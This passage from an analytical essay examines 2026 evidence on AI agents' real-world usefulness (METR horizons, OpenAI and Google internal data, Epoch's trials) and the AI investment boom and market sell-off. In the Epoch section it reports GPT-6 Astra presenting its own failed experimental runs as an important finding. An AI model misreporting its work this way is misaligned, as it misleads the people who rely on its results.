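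Running a model on tasks near the limit of its ability is therefore expensive, but METR's data do not show that newer models cost more per hour of human work replaced on the longer tasks they complete. Ord also warned that METR had estimated the prices of OpenAI's reasoning models from the price of o1, which was unusually expensive, so the true costs of GPT-5 and o3 may have been several times lower.

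## How test results compare with real work

METR's tasks come with written instructions and scoring rules that office work often lacks, so an employer can learn little from a longer time horizon unless agents also get better at ordinary work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how their own staff use agents, and Epoch AI and METR tested the newest models on work that takes human judgement to mark.

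### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegated

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to decide whether each delegated task succeeded, and groups the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed. It leaves out tasks whose outcome is uncertain. If, for example, 40 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 40 clearly fail and 20 are unclear, the reported success rate is 50 per cent, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent.

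In November OpenAI published a second post with the same main title and an updated method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help on 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve finished models.

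OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If half of their tasks were monitoring and half were serving code, agents would succeed on 52 per cent overall at the rates above. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the figure would rise to about 66 per cent without any improvement in the models. The September post reports that researchers had greatly increased their use of agents for monitoring, but also that they were delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would push success rates down. The doubling in the two-to-four-hour band is therefore good evidence that agents became more useful to these researchers, but weaker evidence of how much the models improved.

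Counting only unaided successes is also a strict standard. In the six months before the September post, people intervened at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI announced in the same post that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do some well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The agents' success with human help partly explains how OpenAI could make this claim, because its definition of an intern includes human direction.

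### Google's finding on research speed

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published with its new model in October 2026, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Agents were automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet" (October 2026) that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

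A change that an engineer steered may have turned out well, so the 88 per cent is not a failure rate. But the figure helps explain how AI can write most of the code without speeding up the whole process much. If agents took over half of a researcher's work and did it instantly, the researcher could at most double their output, because the other half would take as long as before. OpenAI likewise expects that as agents take over the easier tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate will fill more of researchers' time and limit the pace of progress.

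### Naam's comparison with the test-based forecasts

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) uses both companies' data to criticise forecasts based on METR's chart. He argues that these forecasts greatly exaggerate the length of task that agents can complete in real research, and that the gap between the forecasts and actual performance is growing.

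Naam compares time horizons extrapolated from tests with those in companies' internal data, both at 80 per cent success. He calculates the test-based horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR time horizons. When he matches the models to those behind the internal data, the test-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, he estimates a test-based horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

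Under METR's formula, agents can complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks and still reach 80 per cent success only when tasks are as short as twelve minutes. If each band in OpenAI's data is represented by its geometric midpoint, doubling task length from 2.8 to 5.7 hours lowered success only from 46 to 35 per cent in October. Because success changes slowly with length, tasks have to be much shorter before it reaches 80 per cent.

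| | 50% horizon from OpenAI's data | 80% horizon from OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation comes close to Naam's 12 minutes. It also fits his claim that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

But the 80 per cent figures are sensitive to small changes in the results, because they lie far outside the range of the two bands. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33 per cent instead of 35, the 80 per cent horizon would be 24 minutes. At 37 per cent, it would be less than ten minutes. Better results on long tasks flatten the curve, which shortens the estimated horizon at high reliability, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.6. The growth of the 50 per cent horizon is more certain, because that horizon was close to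 the shorter band in October.

### Objections to Naam's ratios

One of three critics' objections that Naam lists is that the ECI might not be the best measure. METR's existing tasks were too short to measure the newest models directly, so converting from the ECI means extending an old relationship into a range where nobody has checked it well. The estimate of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's corrected 80 per cent horizon for Opus 4.6, released in February, was 1.2 hours. To reach 26.7 hours by September, the horizon would have had to double about every month and a half. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported in November, it would have reached about 4.6 hours, or 23 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Other reasonable curves would double METR's starting figure and raise the ratio to about 46. Naam's matched ratio of 33 falls within this range, but his ratios of 133 and 177 are probably too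 high.

The second objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude "led" work when it did most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and Claude itself provided some of the ratings. In an outside assessment, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration.

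Neither figure measures success on delegated tasks, so neither can be compared with OpenAI's 46 per cent. METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible, and they leave outsiders unable to rule out a large lead.

To close the gap that Naam describes, Anthropic's agents would need an 80 per cent horizon of more than six hours on this kind of work, against OpenAI's 12 minutes. Comparisons of the companies' released models make a lead that large unlikely. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra level at the top of the ECI. METR (2026) did judge a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but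 closing the gap would require a lead of more than thirtyfold.

The third objection is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a fault in someone else's system, or to make a wrong idea work. METR's collection contains few such tasks, because METR times people who succeed. If a fifth of real tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80 per cent success. The table applies the same rough calculation to OpenAI's October data, counting only the tasks that could be done.

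| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon on possible tasks | 80% horizon on possible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| 10% | 3 hours | 26 minutes |
| 30% | 5.7 hours | 78 minutes |

Impossible tasks could explain part of the gap between test results and real work, but not all of it. If 10 per cent of tasks were impossible, the gap would shrink by more than a third. Even if 30 per cent were impossible, it would still be far too large to ignore. Agents succeeded on 79 per cent of monitoring tasks, so at most 21 per cent of those were impossible, though the share could be higher in other kinds of work.

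A larger problem may be that METR and OpenAI base their hours on people who know the code to different degrees. METR uses the hours of skilled newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to repair METR's own software. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know its code, a task that takes one of them 12 minutes might take an outsider between 1 and 3.6 hours. Naam's matched ratio of 33 would fall to between about 2 and 7. OpenAI's September post mentions only the time "a human" would take, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies.

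The ratio is also a poor measure of how much the technology still has to improve. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little between 2 and 30 minutes on METR's tasks. If the same is true of delegated research tasks, a small improvement could move an agent's horizon from 12 minutes to 30.

There is still a gap between test results and real work. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original collection, according to Newsroom America. Naam is right that METR's hours don't measure how long a job an agent can take over in an office. His figure of 33 is best treated as an upper estimate, since the impossible tasks and the different human times both inflate it.

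### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

Epoch AI avoided the problem of estimated hours by judging models' work as it would judge its employees' work. As Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*, Epoch tested six models in November on tasks from its own everyday work. None met its standard for employees, although the two models in the title had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

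In a similar trial in October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. The models had to find the relevant background and use tools, as an employee would. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the marking criteria on average, below the 100 per cent at which Epoch would hand a task over to AI.

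In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 put too much information in a graphic that was meant to match Epoch's style, even though it had many examples to follow. Models did better at coding and data analysis, where the tasks were clearly defined.

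A score of 65 per cent does not mean that AI can do 65 per cent of the work, because the models may have met the easier criteria and a person still has to find and fix the mistakes. In the pilot experiment, a reader who trusted the summary would have drawn a false conclusion. A model's average score could also rise from 40 to 90 per cent without Epoch handing any tasks over to AI, so a count of automated tasks can stay at zero during years of steady improvement.

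Epoch removed basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now use AI for that step. Removing tasks that models have mastered keeps the trial difficult, but it also hides some of their progress. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are too few to give a general rate of automation, but they show that the models with the best benchmark scores can still make mistakes that Epoch would not accept from its staff.

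### METR's tests of judgement

A computer cannot check whether someone has chosen a good research direction, and it may take months to find out. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included tasks that require this kind of judgement.

In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful when they scored them. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America, relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar" on designing tests. A year earlier, METR had rated models "clearly below the bar".

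The two results for test design are consistent if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. A researcher might not choose to build even a competent design. In that case, the models improved during the year but were not yet contributing ideas of their own that METR wanted. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Scoring depends on a few experts, whose standards may differ and may rise as they see better work.

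OpenAI's researchers also complained about their agents' poor research judgement and "AI slop" in interviews for the November post, according to The Rundown AI. They said that people came up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra discussed in the interviews, but that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some evidence that agents have begun to contribute to harder parts of research, though it comes from employees' recollections.

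### The developer trials of 2025 and 2026

The best-known evidence that tests exaggerate AI's usefulness is now mainly of historical interest. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

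Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent. Random assignment made this much stronger evidence than a survey, and the result cast doubt on productivity figures based on users' impressions. But the result applied to early-2025 tools and to experts working on code they knew very well, where an assistant could help least.

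METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes follow-up data, published in February, that differ from the earlier result and suggest that more recent models speed developers up materially. METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable. Some developers refused to take part, or left certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to save them time and did not want to work without it.

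When developers withhold the jobs that AI speeds up most, most of the benefit can go unmeasured. Suppose AI cuts one ten-hour job to two hours and another to nine, saving 45 per cent of the time overall. If the developer withholds the first job, the measured saving is only 10 per cent. METR therefore thought the true speedup was probably larger than its raw data suggested.

Many developers had also begun to run agents on several jobs at once. If a developer runs three jobs at the same time and each takes three hours, all three are done in three hours, but a study that adds up the time for each job would count nine. A trial that compares whole weeks of work could avoid this overcount, but developers would have to give up AI for weeks.

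### Rising from a lower level

AI models have become more successful at real work. OpenAI's agents completed twice the share of two-to-four-hour tasks in October as in March. METR's researchers rated the models' test designs higher than they had a year before, and in METR's developer trials, AI slowed developers down at first but later sped them up. These measures have different weaknesses, so the same error is unlikely to have produced all three improvements.

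The pace of change is harder to establish. In the rough calculation from OpenAI's data, the 50 per cent horizon grew from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours in seven months, doubling about every five months. At METR's reported doubling time of 3.6 months, a test horizon would have grown almost fourfold in that time, compared with 2.6-fold for OpenAI's tasks, and the gap between them would have widened by about half. That supports Naam's claim that the gap is growing. However, the increase is much smaller than his 80 per cent figures suggest, and a change in what researchers delegate could account for it.

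OpenAI's researchers seem to find agents valuable well before they become dependable. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Part of the rise came from more expensive models, and the researchers do not pay for the computing themselves. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would hypothetically give up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the best agents for three months.

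An agent that fails half the time can still help a researcher who can easily spot failures and try again, but it may save little time when someone has to check all its work. At OpenAI, agents' success on long tasks has been rising quickly, but the tasks they complete four times in five may still be only minutes long. This pattern is poor evidence of a stall, but it gives companies a reason to adopt agents more slowly than test scores would suggest, which makes early returns on AI investment less certain.

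## The AI investment boom and the market fall of autumn 2026

Companies that build AI data centres spend most of the money before they earn revenue from customers. The boom has therefore depended on investors and lenders willing to provide money up front and wait for a return. By the autumn of 2026, many of them were asking when that return would come.

### Where the money came from

Most of the money came from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the world's largest cloud-computing networks. In February 2026 Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned roughly $650 billion of capital expenditure for the year, more than four times what they had spent in 2023. They could pay for much of it with profits from older businesses such as advertising, retail and office software. If one of them builds too much, its shareholders lose money, but the company is unlikely to go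 bankrupt.

As the plans outgrew those profits, the companies borrowed more. In October 2025 Meta and funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl set up a joint venture to build a $27 billion data centre in Louisiana. The venture sold bonds to raise most of the money and rents the site to Meta. The debt belongs to the venture, but the bondholders rely on Meta's rent.

"Neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out AI chips, are in a weaker position because they have no older business to fall back on. CoreWeave has borrowed billions of dollars against its Nvidia chips, which lose value quickly. Rising interest rates hurt these companies first because they have to keep borrowing to grow.

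### A circular deal in numbers

Some of the money came from the companies that sold the equipment. In September 2025 Nvidia and OpenAI announced a plan for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. Nvidia also owned shares in CoreWeave, sold it chips, and agreed to pay for computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. Critics call such deals circular because the supplier's money comes back to it as sales.

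Suppose a chip supplier buys $10 billion of new shares in an AI company, which spends all the money on the supplier's chips. The chips cost $2.5 billion to make.

| Step | Supplier's cash | AI company's cash |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| AI company buys chips | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Supplier pays to make the chips | −$2.5 billion | no change |
| Total | −$2.5 billion | no change |

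The supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $7.5 billion of gross profit, although it has less cash than before and no outside customer has paid anything. It now owns shares with a nominal value of $10 billion in exchange for chips that cost it $2.5 billion.

If the AI company fails, the supplier loses only the $2.5 billion, but the supplier's shareholders may lose far more. If they had expected the $7.5 billion profit to recur every year and valued the supplier at 20 times its annual profit, the deal would have added $150 billion to the supplier's market value. That value would disappear once the supplier stopped funding its customer.

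Borrowing passes much of the risk to lenders. Suppose the AI company adds a $20 billion loan to the supplier's $10 billion and buys $30 billion of chips, which last five years. The chips cost the supplier $7.5 billion to make, so it ends up with $12.5 billion more cash. If outside customers pay the AI company $8 billion a year more than it costs to run the chips, it can repay the loan and leave a profit for shareholders. At $5 billion a year, the income almost exactly covers the loan with 8 per cent interest and shareholders get nothing, while at any less the lenders lose money too.

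Circular deals can therefore have value, and suppliers in many industries lend to their customers. But these deals make sales a poor guide to demand, because a supplier can report strong sales for years before anyone finds out whether outside customers will pay enough.

### OpenAI's income and losses

OpenAI is the best-documented case of a company that spends more than it earns. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's revenue growth between July and September to new models, lower prices and agents that automate customers' work. The company's adjusted operating loss also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

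| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $6.7 billion | $10 billion |
| Adjusted operating loss | $10.1 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Implied costs | $16.8 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss per dollar of revenue | $1.50 | $1.09 |

OpenAI's costs rose by $4.1 billion while its revenue rose by $3.3 billion, so its loss grew even though the last row looks encouraging. The loss will shrink only when revenue grows by more dollars than costs do.

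"Adjusted" means that the loss leaves out some expenses. The Chinese financial site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026) reports that the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, and that including it would bring the loss to $13.5 billion. The article also notes that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent. The reported totals do not separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of developing new models. That breakdown matters because losing money on every answer would be a much worse problem than spending the profits from answers on research.

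OpenAI's annualized revenue, a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of September, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). That implies about $4.2 billion in the latest month, compared with an average of $3.3 billion a month over the quarter, so sales were growing fast. They then seem to have levelled off, as annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is too short to establish a trend, and price cuts can hold revenue flat while customers use more.

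In September, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. Axios (October 2026), in "OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported", explained that the higher number counted sales through partners in full. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model and the cloud company passes on $20 to the developer, the higher figure includes the full $100 and the lower figure includes only the $20. Landymore writes that many people took the lower figure as an admission that AI companies' finances were weaker than their leaders had suggested.

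Anthropic counts revenue by the more generous method, so its third-quarter figure of about $17 billion is not directly comparable with OpenAI's $10 billion. Epoch AI put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the same months at almost $10 billion, nearly 60 per cent of that revenue. Anthropic also has to pay its staff and its partners' share of sales, but OpenAI's losses are clearly not a reliable guide to every AI developer's finances.

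### Returns to the businesses that buy AI

Developers can keep raising revenue only if their customers think AI is worth the price. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's "Goldman crunches the layoff math" (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, more than 60 per cent do.

"The state of AI in 2026" (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37 per cent of the companies surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees no payoff from AI outside the technology industry. Apollo's investments in data centres give it a reason to be optimistic about AI, but it also sells investors alternatives to technology shares.

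McKinsey's figure can miss progress because it counts companies, not the size of the effect. If AI added 1 per cent to profits at 37 out of 100 companies last year and 3 per cent at the same companies this year, the figure would still be 37 per cent. Competition can also keep a benefit from showing up in profits. If every accounting firm uses AI to do audits in half the time and then cuts its fees, the clients gain and the firms' profits stay the same. But managers who report a benefit may be wrong, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial were about how much time AI had saved them.

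These surveys are weak evidence that AI is useless to businesses, but they are a problem for investors whose plans assume that businesses will soon pay several times as much for it. For now, companies are still buying. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company's sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of its revenue. Many of those customers are presumably paying for a benefit they expect but cannot yet measure, and they could cut back if it does not appear.

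### From the October record to the November sell-off

Professional investors were unusually committed to technology shares just as prices peaked. Each month, Bank of America asks fund managers whether they hold more or less of each kind of share than its weight in the market. Its October survey ran from the 2nd to the 8th, and the Nasdaq Composite had its record close on the 6th. 金融界's *美银调查拉响“拥挤警报* (2026) reports that managers holding extra technology shares outnumbered those holding less by 37 percentage points, the widest margin since August 2020. Yet 45 per cent of the managers expected an AI bubble in 2027.

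Prices began to slip in mid-October. US interest rates had risen in late summer, and investors worried that expensive borrowing would slow the construction of data centres. On 3 November the Democrats won the midterm elections, and voters in several places backed limits on data centres. American shares as a whole had their best day in three months on 4 November, according to the Associated Press's *A wipeout for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), but Nvidia fell 3.2 per cent.

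The next day almost everything fell. The table's figures come from *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, except for the S&P 500's fall, which comes from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Index or company | Change on 5 November |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −4.4% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% |
| Philadelphia semiconductor index | −12% |
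| AMD (chips) | −17% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −9% |
| CoreWeave (neocloud) | −10% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | −2.2% each |

The companies that sell or rent out chips fell much further than the hyperscalers that buy them, as one would expect if investors feared construction delays, because Nvidia loses a sale when a project is delayed while Amazon keeps its cash for longer. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that possible pauses in construction put around 30 per cent of the US data-centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Reuters and the Associated Press both attributed the fall to politics and borrowing costs, and neither mentioned a disappointing model.

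Lenders were more worried about CoreWeave than about Intel. A credit default swap is insurance against a borrower failing to repay, and the annual price of five years' cover on CoreWeave's debt rose to a record 12.7 per cent of the sum insured. If lenders recover 40 per cent after a default, a common assumption, this price implies about a 19 per cent chance of default each year and about 65 per cent over five years. The true chance is probably lower, because insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Intel's price also reached a record, but it was only 1.5 per cent, which implies about a 12 per cent chance of default over five years.

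### Nvidia's chief executive and Anthropic's share sale

One of the largest price movements of the autumn had little to do with AI. On 12 November NVIDIA announced that Jensen Huang had resigned after 33 years in charge and made its finance chief, Colette Kress, interim chief executive. The resignation followed a two-week personal scandal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately*).

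Nvidia reinstated Huang less than two weeks later, and its shares rose 31 per cent in a day. This added nearly $1 trillion to the company's market value, according to headlines in the Chinese market report *美股半导体股跌幅扩大* (每日经济新闻, 2026). Chip shares also rose, but lost most of the gain the next day, 24 November. Ehsan (2026), in *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, found only two similar episodes in three decades. Estimates of long-term demand for AI cannot have changed that much in two days.

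Bank of America's November survey came out between Huang's departure and his return. Fund managers had made their largest monthly cut to technology holdings since June 2006, and the percentage overweight in technology minus the percentage underweight fell from 37 points to 12. John (2026) reports for Reuters, in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, that a record 38 per cent said companies were investing too much. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) adds that only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending. The managers most often named the hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis.

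Only 3 per cent of them predicted a recession, and they held just 3.6 per cent of their assets in cash. More of them were still overweight in technology shares than underweight, so they had become cautious without abandoning the sector.

Two days after the survey, investors bought $81.3 billion of Anthropic's shares in the largest initial public offering in history. SpaceX had set the previous record in June with $75 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares sold at $83 and began trading at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). By early trading on 24 November, the shares had fallen to about $80, so people who had bought at the opening price had lost 28 per cent in three trading days.

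Anthropic's offering is the best evidence against describing November 2026 as the start of an AI winter. A fall in share prices makes existing shareholders poorer, but it cuts off a developer's funding only if the developer can't raise new money. Anthropic raised a record sum two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off. OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, about 25 times its annualized revenue, although it had postponed its listing until 2027. Conditions were much harder for the neoclouds. CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their market value in a month, and new loans would have been very expensive for CoreWeave.

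Chip shares fell by more than 10 per cent in both October and November, the first time since 2008 that they had done so in two consecutive months (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). They lost about a quarter of their value in total. The PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index was still up 35.9 per cent for the year after a drop on 2 December (EconoTimes, 2026, *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop*). To be up that much after losing a quarter of its value, it must have risen by roughly 80 per cent in the first nine months. The index passed 10,000 on 3 December and fell 6.4 per cent the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*).

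### Marcus, Zitron and Cahn

Gary Marcus argues that the bubble is ending, pointing mainly to AI companies' losses and Nvidia's retreat from financing its customers. OpenAI's accounts support the point about losses. Nvidia's retreat matters because a supplier's sales can fall once it stops financing them, as in the worked example. But Anthropic's share sale shows that other investors were still willing to invest very large sums. Marcus has long favoured a different approach to AI, so a loss of faith in language models would help his side of a scientific dispute. However, he accepted in November that the models might still be improving. His financial argument is more credible because it doesn't depend on their progress stalling.

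Ed Zitron, a writer and podcaster, is more dismissive of the technology. In "The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble" (July 2025), he calculated that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Tesla would have spent more than $560 billion in two years for about $35 billion of AI revenue, or $16 for every dollar earned. This exaggerates the imbalance, because the buildings and chips will still produce revenue after those two years. AI revenue has also grown substantially since then. But he was right that revenue would have to grow enormously to justify the spending, and that the leading developers were far from profitable. His low opinion of what language models can do looks less justified, given their results in mathematics and programming since 2025. Zitron runs a public-relations firm and sells subscriptions to a newsletter known for attacking the AI industry, so he too has an interest in keeping his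 audience.

David Cahn had pointed out the gap between spending and revenue a year before Zitron. In "AI's $600B Question" (June 2024), written for the venture capital firm Sequoia, he started with Nvidia's expected sales of $150 billion a year. He doubled this to $300 billion because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre. He then doubled it again, assuming that the companies renting the computing power need to keep half their revenue as gross profit. A year of chip purchases would therefore have to produce $600 billion of revenue to pay for itself.

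If chips last five years, justifying the 2024 purchases takes $120 billion in revenue a year. OpenAI's annualized revenue and four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue add up to about $118 billion, which is roughly enough. But developers and cloud companies have bought more chips every year since, and each year's purchases require additional revenue. After five years of buying at the 2024 rate, the industry would need $600 billion a year, and Nvidia's sales have grown well beyond the 2024 rate. Other companies' AI revenue narrows the gap but probably doesn't close it.

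Cahn has good grounds for calling the spending unsustainable in "Hope Amidst the AI Carnage", published on 30 November 2026, and his optimism about the technology fits the evidence from tests. Together, these views also suit an early-stage investor, because if data-centre builders have bought too much equipment, start-ups can rent computing power cheaply while the losses fall mostly on other people's shareholders and lenders. This is a reason to check his claims about capability against independent measurements. His warning about spending is harder to attribute to self-interest, since he first gave it when enthusiasm for AI was helping venture capital firms raise money.

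## What happens to capability if spending falls

If data-centre spending falls because it is unsustainable, as Cahn argues, today's models will still work, but new ones may improve more slowly. Developers use the chips this money buys to train models, run experiments and serve customers, and a funding cut would affect each of these at a different speed.

### From capital to chips

Large investments take years to turn into usable computing power. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates the delay.

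| Step | Developer's investment in compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

A developer short of money can quickly postpone a training run, stop hiring or decline to order more chips. Builders are more likely to finish a data centre they have mostly paid for. Computing capacity can therefore keep growing for a year or two after investors turn cautious, and can take just as long to recover when they return.

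Installed chips would also keep working for years after spending fell. OpenAI's stock of computing power was growing about 2.2-fold a year in mid-2025. At that rate, more than half of it comes from chips less than a year old. If each chip works for five years and the owner stops buying, 92 per cent of the stock is left after two years, 81 per cent after three and 56 per cent after four. Somebody still has to pay for electricity, but if the owner goes bankrupt, creditors can sell or rent out the chips.

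The existing stock of chips is large enough to train strong models. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 calculations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. About 64,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 30 per cent of their top speed, could do 10^26 calculations in two months. xAI installed more than 100,000 H100s in its Colossus data centre to train Grok 3.

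Published methods remain available without further spending. Anyone with enough chips can repeat the training that DeepSeek described, and people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it if its developer shuts down. Access to closed models is less certain, because the developer can withdraw one that costs too much to run, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5.

### Separating better methods from bigger runs

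To estimate how much progress would continue without more chips, researchers need to know how much of past progress came from better methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and used it to make such an estimate. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks:

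score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. If α is 3, two models with capabilities of 2 and 2.5 score 50 and 82 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2. On one with a difficulty of 0.5, they score about 99 and nearly 100 per cent, so the easier test hardly separates them. Models can be compared even if they take different sets of tests. If one takes tests X and Y and another takes Y and Z, their scores on Y put all three tests on one scale.

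In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall ECI scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable leads 167 to 164, so a model with a small overall lead can still trail in a particular field. The choice of benchmarks seems to matter less for overall scores. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and found a correlation of 0.95 across 118 model versions.

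Developers keep their own versions of the index, which can include unreleased models. Anthropic calls its version the AECI, and Google has an internal capability index.

Ho and colleagues then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k ln F + b

Here k is the gain from using more compute, and b is the quality of the training method. Models in the same family are trained by the same method and differ only in compute, so comparing them gives an estimate of k. The researchers did this for three generations of Meta's open-weight Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among the best models from all developers, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach the same capability therefore fell each year by a factor of about e^(0.297/0.168), or six.

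The sixfold estimate is very uncertain because it depends heavily on k. If extra compute helps only a little, better methods must explain more of the progress. The first two Llama generations imply annual efficiency gains of about fivefold and fourfold, but Llama 3.1 implies twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

### If training compute stopped growing

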